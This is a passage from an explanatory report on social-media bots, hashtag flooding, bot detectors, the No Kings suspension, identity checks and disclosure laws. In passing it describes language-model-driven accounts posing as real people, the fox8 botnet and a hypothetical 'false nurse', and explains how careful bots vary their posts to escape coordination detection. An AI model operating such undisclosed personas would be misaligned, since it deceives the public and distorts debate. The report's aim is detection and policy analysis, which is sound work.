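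### What StratCom's experiment found about account supply

Limits per account are weak if accounts cost almost nothing. The best recent figures on this come from NATO StratCom COE, which since 2019 has tested how well platforms resist commercial manipulation. For the round published in January 2026, it registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts between September and November 2025.

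The team then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten providers and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. The purchases included 37,814 likes and 17,553 comments. StratCom puts the cost at €252 but gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so it's unclear what the ordinary engagement cost.

The team checked the fake engagement for four weeks and looked for the accounts again after five weeks. The table also lists average account prices from three markets.

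| Platform | Price of an account, euro cents | Accounts removed | Fake engagement left | Price per surviving account, euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% | 1 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% | 7 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% | 15 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% | 8 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% | 14 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% | about 1,790 |

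(StratCom gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement.)

The last column divides the price by the share of accounts that survived. It is a rough guide, because the accounts sold in the shops may differ from those that deliver likes. Still, it suggests that X's accounts are less cheap than they look, since an operator who wants an account to last five weeks pays about as much on X as on TikTok.

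Platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But five weeks is too slow to stop a flood like the Russian attack, which was over in two days. On VKontakte and Bluesky, most or all of the engagement stayed after many of the accounts were gone. If a platform also left the bots' posts up, removing the accounts wouldn't clear the hashtag. StratCom didn't test hashtag floods, though, and a platform might react faster to thousands of identical posts than to bought likes.

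Reporting the accounts helped little. Five days after StratCom reported a sample of the accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of those reported to it, and X had removed 2.5%. TikTok cleaned up the posts that StratCom showed it but not similar activity on other posts.

Account prices and rate limits work much better together than separately. To add 90 posts a minute to one hashtag for a day, an operator needs 2,592 accounts if each account is limited to 50 posts. Those accounts would cost €34 at X's price and €1,853 at VKontakte's, which might deter a small advertiser but not a government.

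### Sign-up checks and accounts held in reserve

StratCom also wrote software to register accounts automatically. On TikTok and YouTube, it didn't have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs. X and Instagram usually required one, but operators can pay another service to solve it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automatically created accounts at once, although Bluesky had let the team register others by hand without difficulty. VKontakte was the only platform where the team couldn't automate registration, because it requires a mobile app.

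Phone checks raise the price of bot accounts a little, but shops also sell text-message verification. Stricter identity checks would cost operators more but would put anonymous dissidents at risk.

Sign-up checks don't affect accounts that already exist. If Nikita Bier was right about the Chinese government's pool of old accounts, X restricted registration too late to stop the government from using them. The platform has to find such accounts while they are idle. Thomas and colleagues showed that this was possible when they traced the Russian bots to a pool of nearly a million accounts, most of them still unused.

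Deleting the whole pool would have been risky, though, because an error rate of about 4% would have meant removing roughly 39,000 legitimate accounts. Silence is also normal, since many people read for years without posting. A platform could instead require long-dormant accounts to verify themselves again before their posts appear in search. This would slow a flood from accounts reactivated together, but it would also delay someone who hasn't posted in years and wants to report a fire.

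### The suspension of No Kings

On 17 October 2026, the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held thousands of events across the United States to encourage early voting. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that Instagram took the coalition's account offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the protests. The account stayed offline for around 90 minutes, and the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m.

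Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised that evening and said that posting, sharing or commenting "at very high frequencies" could trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a few times in the previous 24 hours.

Stone gave a different explanation the next day. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), he said that a tool from Claude, Anthropic's AI, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that "resembled automated bot traffic". An automated review caught the mistake about an hour later. Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) adds that Meta needed more time to restore the organisers' access.

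If the second explanation is right, Meta's software correctly detected a program but responded in the wrong way. Reading a hashtag doesn't crowd out other posts, so Meta could have slowed down the tool's requests and left the account online. A check of the hashtag itself would have found only a few posts from the coalition, all about the protests.

The coalition also said it had heard that #NoKings posts were inaccessible or seemed suppressed across Meta's platforms, but nobody seems to have measured this. Legum places the suspension in a series of "errors" that affected Trump's critics. He asked Meta whether the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and Meta did not answer that question. A crude rule can lead to such a suspension without any political motive, and only Meta has the records to show which rule its software applied.

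*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. But an average doesn't show how the errors are distributed, and a mistake that silences organisers during a protest does more harm than one made at an ordinary time.

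Adding human reviewers would help only if they acted quickly. During the Brazilian election that same month, Meta promised a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. A reviewer with the same two-hour limit might not have looked at the No Kings account until it was already back online.

Most users wait much longer. Notebookcheck reports on Camille Hanson, an English teacher with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion under its fraud rules without saying which post was at fault, and it rejected her appeal a week later. By comparison, if software wrongly moves a post down one hashtag's results, followers can still see it, and it can move back up within minutes.

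### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't ban flooding, and its rules on removing illegal content don't apply to floods of legal posts such as football scores or holiday photographs.

But Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to elections, public debate and freedom of expression. They must consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", which covers a flood by bots. Article 35 then requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing their ranking, design or terms of use. The Act doesn't set a maximum share of junk in search results or a deadline for clearing a flooded hashtag. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its annual worldwide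 turnover.

One of the Act's protections could make flooding easier. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A simple way to comply is to show the newest posts first, but that view is the easiest to flood. Ranking posts by their relevance to the hashtag, in the same way for everyone, would also meet the requirement.

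The Act also protects people whom a platform restricts by mistake. The platform must give reasons and handle complaints, and users can take a dispute to an independent body. Because complaints and disputes take time, these rights would help someone like Hanson more than the organisers of a protest that ends the same afternoon.

Enforcement of the Act had done little about floods by the end of 2025. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its measures against information manipulation. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other failings: a misleading blue checkmark, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. In December 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over the Romanian presidential election. That case covers coordinated manipulation and automated exploitation,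 and was still undecided a year later.

StratCom found that fake engagement was still widely available despite the Act. The higher removal rates it reported in 2025 are weak evidence that the Act is working, because VKontakte, a Russian platform, removed the most accounts. The part of the fine that concerns data may matter more for floods, because researchers with reliable access to public posts could show a regulator how much of a hashtag was junk.

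## Finding and stopping bots that pass as people

The false nurse in Corvell would get past every check for flooding. She posts twice a day, writes only about the hospital and never repeats herself, because a language model generates new wording for each post. To find her, a platform has to examine the account itself or its connections to other accounts.

### How Botometer scored accounts

Botometer, an Indiana University program that began as BotOrNot in 2014, was for years the usual tool for finding bots that pass as people. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked.

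A program of this kind starts with accounts already labelled as bots or people. The labels usually come from people who have looked at the accounts, but researchers have also used bait. In 2011, one team ran accounts that posted meaningless messages, so people were unlikely to follow them, and their many followers turned out to be bots. The labels are never certain, because even experts disagree about accounts that are only partly automated.

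Botometer described each account with more than 1,000 numbers, called features, which covered its profile, friends, retweets and mentions, and the wording, sentiment and timing of its posts. A learning program found combinations of features that separated accounts labelled as bots from accounts labelled as people. It then used those combinations to score new accounts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that looked more automated.

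To count bots, a researcher also had to choose a threshold score and treat every account above it as a bot. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* calls 0.5 the most common choice, but other studies used 0.43 or 0.76. An account that scored 0.6 could therefore be counted as a bot in one study and a person in another. Botometer's developers advised against using a fixed threshold.

Botometer relied on Twitter's free data. Since that access ended in 2023, it has offered only old scores.

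### What Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found

In a 2018 survey of 731 Botometer users, over 80% thought the tool was accurate. *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested its accuracy by checking the scores of 4,134 accounts every day for three months. Most were easy cases: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that generally identified themselves as bots, and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled.

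The first measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 overall, but it was 0.93 when the people were American politicians and only 0.77 when they were German politicians.

An AUC of 0.85 doesn't account for how rare bots are. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their data to simulate 100,000 accounts, 15% of them bots, and applied the 0.76 threshold. Botometer missed 80% of the bots, catching about 3,000 of 15,000. It also flagged roughly 2,100 people, who made up 41% of the flagged accounts. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, three-quarters of the flagged accounts were human.

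Twenty-seven politicians scored above 0.76, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found some automation in only one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been active. The scores also changed enough over the three months that about 27% of the self-declared bots crossed the threshold at least once, so a study's results could depend on the day its authors ran the program.

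These figures shouldn't be applied to every bot, because many of the test bots were openly automated accounts made for amusement, and Botometer may have been better at spotting the spammers it had trained on. A later version fixed some of the problems. Graphika's claim that Botometer classed half of Congress as bots doesn't fit this test, in which at most 27 of the 502 American politicians could have scored above 0.76. That result presumably came from a lower threshold or another version.

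### Why a good detector can flag more people than bots

When bots are rare, even a much better detector can flag more people than bots. Suppose 5% of a platform's 100,000 accounts are bots, and its detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It catches 4,500 of the 5,000 bots but also flags 4,750 of the 95,000 people, so slightly more than half of the accounts it flags belong to people.

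If b is the share of accounts that are bots, c the share of bots caught and w the share of people wrongly flagged, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots is

b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

The table keeps the same detector and changes only the share of bots.

| Bots among 100,000 accounts | Bots caught | People flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
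| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 43% | 38,700 | 2,850 | 93% |

The last two rows use figures from Ng and Carley's *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025). They combined Twitter data on seven events, with about 200 million users, and found that around 20% of the users were bots on average, and 43% for the 2020 US elections. If that is right, 5% is too low for a heated political discussion, and most accusations there would be correct.

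But Ng and Carley's labels came from another detector, BotHunter, so their 20% includes its mistakes. A detector that caught 90% of bots and wrongly flagged 16% of people would also label about 20% of accounts as bots if only 5% were. Ng and Carley point out that Elon Musk estimated 20% too, but his estimate isn't a measurement that could confirm theirs. Their definition also covers every automated account, including helpful ones such as a bot that posted coronavirus updates, so the share of accounts that are bots posing as people must be lower.

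A platform can accuse fewer people by raising the detector's threshold. If the detector caught half of the bots and flagged 0.5% of people, it would find 2,500 bots and accuse 475 people. That is a better ratio, but the 2,500 bots it missed would likely be the most convincing ones.

### Detectors against AI-written accounts

Bad writing was one of the best clues for detecting bots until bots began using language models. Several detectors from 2026 are designed to make up for the loss of this clue.

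*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* presents a detector trained on imitations of real people. A language model wrote a description of each of 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users, based on their old messages. Another model then replied as that user in a thread the user had answered. In half of the versions, it was also given five similar threads the user had taken part in. The detector learned from the pairs of real and fake replies, in 17 languages.

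Its AUC for a single message was 0.97 on new users from the same data. The best version's AUC was only 0.72 on single tweets from fox8, the botnet exposed by the ChatGPT refusals it posted, because one short tweet contains little evidence. Averaging the scores over all of an account's tweets raised the AUC to 0.99, since the errors partly cancel out. Twenty tweets per account were enough for about 0.97.

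This is encouraging for detecting accounts that post a lot, but less helpful with accounts like those in the data-centre campaign on X, which had posted only two or three times each. The detector was also much weaker in Chinese, with an AUC of about 0.73 for single messages, and text from the larger of the two models was harder to spot. The researchers acknowledge that fox8 is an easy test because its bots date from 2023 and had exposed themselves. They say nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically.

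Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, used features that an operator can't easily rewrite, such as an account's age, its followers and how often it had posted, instead of the content of its posts. The detector was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, it had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for a detector that used only the text of the profile and a single tweet. Simulated rewriting of the bots' tweets lowered the text detector's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. It inevitably left the account-history detector's AUC essentially unchanged, since changing a tweet doesn't change features such as the account's age.

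The people in Katyal's data were also unusual. Nearly half had a verified badge, before Twitter began selling them, and the typical person had close to 10,000 followers, compared with fewer than 200 for the typical bot. It is easier to tell a fairly well-known person from a new account with few followers than to tell a bot from an ordinary person who joined last month. Operators can also get around checks of account history. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, and the hijacked accounts on Bluesky had real histories.

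Katyal's results also show how much the base rate matters in practice. Bots made up 43% of the accounts in the data. The detector caught 89% of them, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots. This means it wrongly flagged about 5% of the people, so its error rates were almost the same as in the example above. Its precision was high because bots were so common in the data. With the same error rates, if only 5% of the accounts had been bots, about 48% of the flagged accounts would have been bots.

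*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines several kinds of evidence. It reads the text, runs two AI-writing detectors on the tweets and records each account's activity as a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then compresses the string, because repetitive activity compresses more than varied activity. The program correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in a set built around fox8 and 97.50% in a simulated set.

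Those high scores don't show that the program would find a new botnet. All the real bots came from fox8, so a detector could do well just by learning to recognise that one botnet. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends harder tests: training on one period and testing on a later one, training on one platform and testing on another, and including real people who post as often as bots do. Detectors often fail such tests as bots' personas change.

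Some bots adapt to detectors. La Gatta and colleagues, using data from an earlier experiment by Kumar and colleagues, studied bots that had learned to avoid suspension by varying how often they posted and when they brought in reserve accounts. Combining participants' reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone. People are unreliable at spotting bots, but they can notice signs that a bot hasn't learned to hide.

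### Finding groups instead of single accounts

Shared features among a botnet's accounts often make it detectable. As Yang and colleagues explain, coordinated bots may look genuine individually and stand out only when compared. Ferrara (2026), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, a survey first published in 2023, also calls for methods that look for signs of coordination across platforms.

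A simple version of coordination detection starts with a list of what each account has done, such as the links it has shared, the posts it has reposted and the people it has replied to. Sharing a popular newspaper article says little about an account, while sharing an obscure link says much more. If n of N accounts have done something, the software can give that action the weight

w = ln(N / n)

It then compares each pair of accounts:

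similarity = (sum of w² for shared actions) / √(sum of w² for all of A's actions × sum of w² for all of B's actions)

The result is 0 if A and B have nothing in common and 1 if they have done exactly the same things. The software links each pair of accounts, weights the link by their similarity, and removes links whose weight is below a chosen value. Groups of accounts that are still connected deserve a closer look.

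Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss Corvell and 20,000 of them share the same newspaper article. The article then has a weight of 1.6. A link has a weight of 9.2 if only 10 accounts share it, 8.5 if 20 do, and 4.6 if 1,000 do.

| Pair of accounts | Links in common | Other links, each shared by 1,000 accounts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | The newspaper article | One each | 0.11 |
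| Two careless bots | The article and both obscure links | One each | 0.88 |
| Two careful bots | The link shared by 10 accounts | Twenty each | 0.17 |

With a cut at 0.5, only the link between the careless bots survives.

The same reasoning applies to timing. Two accounts that each post ten times a day at random moments will post in the same minute about twice a month. If they do so 150 times in a month, somebody has probably scheduled both.

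Looking for patterns across accounts can catch both kinds of bot because it doesn't depend on whether an account looks human. Among botnets that flooded hashtags, researchers found the Syrian one through accounts that kept retweeting each other and the Russian one through shared registration patterns. The fox8 bots posed as people, but they linked to the same websites and replied to each other far more than chance would explain.

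### When coordination detection fails

The careful bots in the table escape detection because each posts 20 ordinary links along with the one they all share. A language model makes this easy, since it can give every account its own hobbies, wording and favourite topics. Varied text also defeats any comparison based on wording.

Bots that are meant to look like a crowd have to support the same view at about the same time, so the more they talk about other things, the less support the operator gets. If software compared only their posts about the hospital, the bots would look more alike, but so would many real residents who agree with each other.

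Real activists are a harder problem, because 500 marchers who paste the organisers' message at noon would form as tight a cluster as 500 bots. So would K-pop fans and the Indian party volunteers who pasted prewritten tweets. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* proposes measuring bursts of activity that several accounts share, but acknowledges that these can come from scheduling software or coordinated human trolls. The threshold for linking accounts is also partly arbitrary, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser warn about such thresholds in group methods as well as in Botometer.

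A cluster shows that accounts act together, but other evidence is needed to show that one person controls them. The platform may have that evidence in its login and device records. For example, 500 volunteers would be using 500 phones in 500 places, while a cheap botnet might be using a few servers. Outside researchers can't make this comparison, so they are more likely to mistake a volunteer campaign for a botnet.

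### X's campaign against chatbot replies

In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that replying this way "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission" (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026).

Bier posted updates on the campaign for about a day, and Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected them. He said most of the accounts had been posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI. Their operators wanted to build an audience and then have AI companies pay them for promotion. These bots had to pass as people worth following, but they had no political aim.

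Bier added that "99.99% of spam on X is economically-motivated". In January he had said that the Chinese government held 5 to 10 million accounts for flooding searches. Both statements could be true if those accounts were mostly idle in July, but he more likely didn't mean the percentage literally.

One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one. Bier said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours, whereas Twitter had let such problems last for months. At that speed, the 40 methods would still have worked for a total of 20 to 30 days. Some operators wrote their replies with Grok, X's own AI, until X blocked that.

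The number of removals is hard to judge without knowing how many such accounts X missed. One user complained that there must be millions left. The number wasn't especially large by X's standards. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reports that in April, Bier said X was suspending up to 208 bots a minute. At that rate, X would remove 42,000 accounts in less than three and a half hours.

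Bier's updates didn't explain how X had found the accounts or how often it was wrong. At least one person said that X had flagged his account as spam by mistake and restored it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. If 1% of the removals were mistakes, they would have affected 420 people.

X suspended a larger group of Japanese users on 3 September, many of whom trade merchandise with other fans. Funaki (2026), in *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）*, reports that X later lifted some of these suspensions and suggests that an update to its AI spam detection caused the wave. X had not confirmed this. The update could have flagged traders by mistake because they repeatedly post similar messages offering to swap badges and keyrings.

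X allows some automated replies. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* that in late August X began letting companies build accounts that answer customers automatically. A company's help account doesn't mislead the customers who write to it about whose views its answers represent, unlike the accounts X removed in July, which posed as independent voices.

### Selfies and other identity checks

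In October 2026, X began asking some users to prove that they were human. It may ask if its systems detect "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Users can record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, the iPhone's face and fingerprint checks (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). X also planned to let people wave a hand at the camera.

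This is a better response to an uncertain score than suspending the account. In the earlier example, the 4,750 people the detector wrongly flagged could clear themselves in a minute, if they have a suitable device and are willing to use it. A journalist's anonymous source might not be willing to send X a video of their face.

The less intrusive checks also prove less. Face ID confirms to an app only that the phone's owner is present, so X can't tell whether the same person has just verified 50 other accounts. A video check could reveal this, but only if X stored people's faces and compared them. Every version of the check shows only that somebody was there at that moment, so the owner of the false nurse's account could pass it and then leave the software to post for the rest of the day.

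Personhood credentials are meant to limit how many accounts each person can have without revealing who anyone is. In a 2024 proposal, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and their co-authors require that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to use it to trace what that person does online, even if the issuer and the websites share their records.

In a simple version, a person visits an issuer, such as a government office, which confirms that they haven't had a credential before. Their phone creates a secret number s, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. To join a platform called P, the phone calculates

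pseudonym = H(s, P)

where H is a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards to s. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that the issuer signed the secret, without revealing the secret or the signature. If the same person tries to open a second account on P, the calculation gives the same pseudonym, and the platform notices. On another platform it gives a different one, and the two look unrelated.

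If a platform allowed three accounts per credential, the Zurich researchers would have needed 12 people for their 34 Reddit accounts, and the 400 accounts that praised the Trump administration would have needed 134. The limit would also hinder large floods such as the Russian attack of 2011, which would have taken more than 8,600 people. But three people could have held the seven accounts that flooded #Syria.

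Operators could rent credentials from people who need the money, so the limit would make accounts more expensive but not impossible to get. The credential also doesn't show who writes the posts.

The privacy objections concern the issuer and the phone more than the mathematics. A government that issues credentials can refuse them to its opponents. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises instead of relying on identity papers, but in March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting such data in the country. In the simple version above, police who seize a phone and extract the secret can calculate the owner's pseudonym on every platform. A dissident might be safer without a credential, but would be shut out of platforms that required one.

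### Disclosure laws and labels

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require operators to disclose their bots. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids passing a bot off as a person to people in the state in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. It applies only if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote, and an operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

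The law leaves out much of what this literature describes. It counts an account as a bot only if a person is responsible for practically none of its posts or actions, so it may not cover an account that a person and a program share. If Corvell were in California, the law would cover the false nurse if the town were voting on the hospital, but probably not if the council were deciding the matter itself. The law also doesn't require platforms to look for bots. An early draft would have made them investigate reports and remove bots, but legislators took that requirement out after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people would use it to silence anonymous human speakers.

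Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader and has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to talk to people must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers until February 2027 to mark output from systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

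Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator who reads each post before it goes up, as the Zurich team did, might try to use that exception. The larger problem is that someone running a secret campaign from another country won't disclose this, and the authorities have to find the bot before they can fine anyone.

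Platforms can add labels themselves. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X was testing automatic labels in November for posts that AI may have generated. Such labels depend on detectors, which are weakest on short posts. They also can't establish whether an account is a bot, since someone who writes in a second language may use AI to polish every post, and a bot can repost things that people wrote. If readers get used to the labels, they may trust an unlabelled bot more than they did before.

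Even perfect disclosure would do little against a flood. Disclosure corrects a false belief about who is speaking, and the accounts that fill #CorvellMarch with holiday photographs don't depend on that belief. Their operator could write "automated account" on every profile and stay within California's law, and the posts would still push genuine ones down a newest-first view just as fast. The labels would help only if the platform let readers hide every labelled post, and then the operator would have a reason to leave them off.
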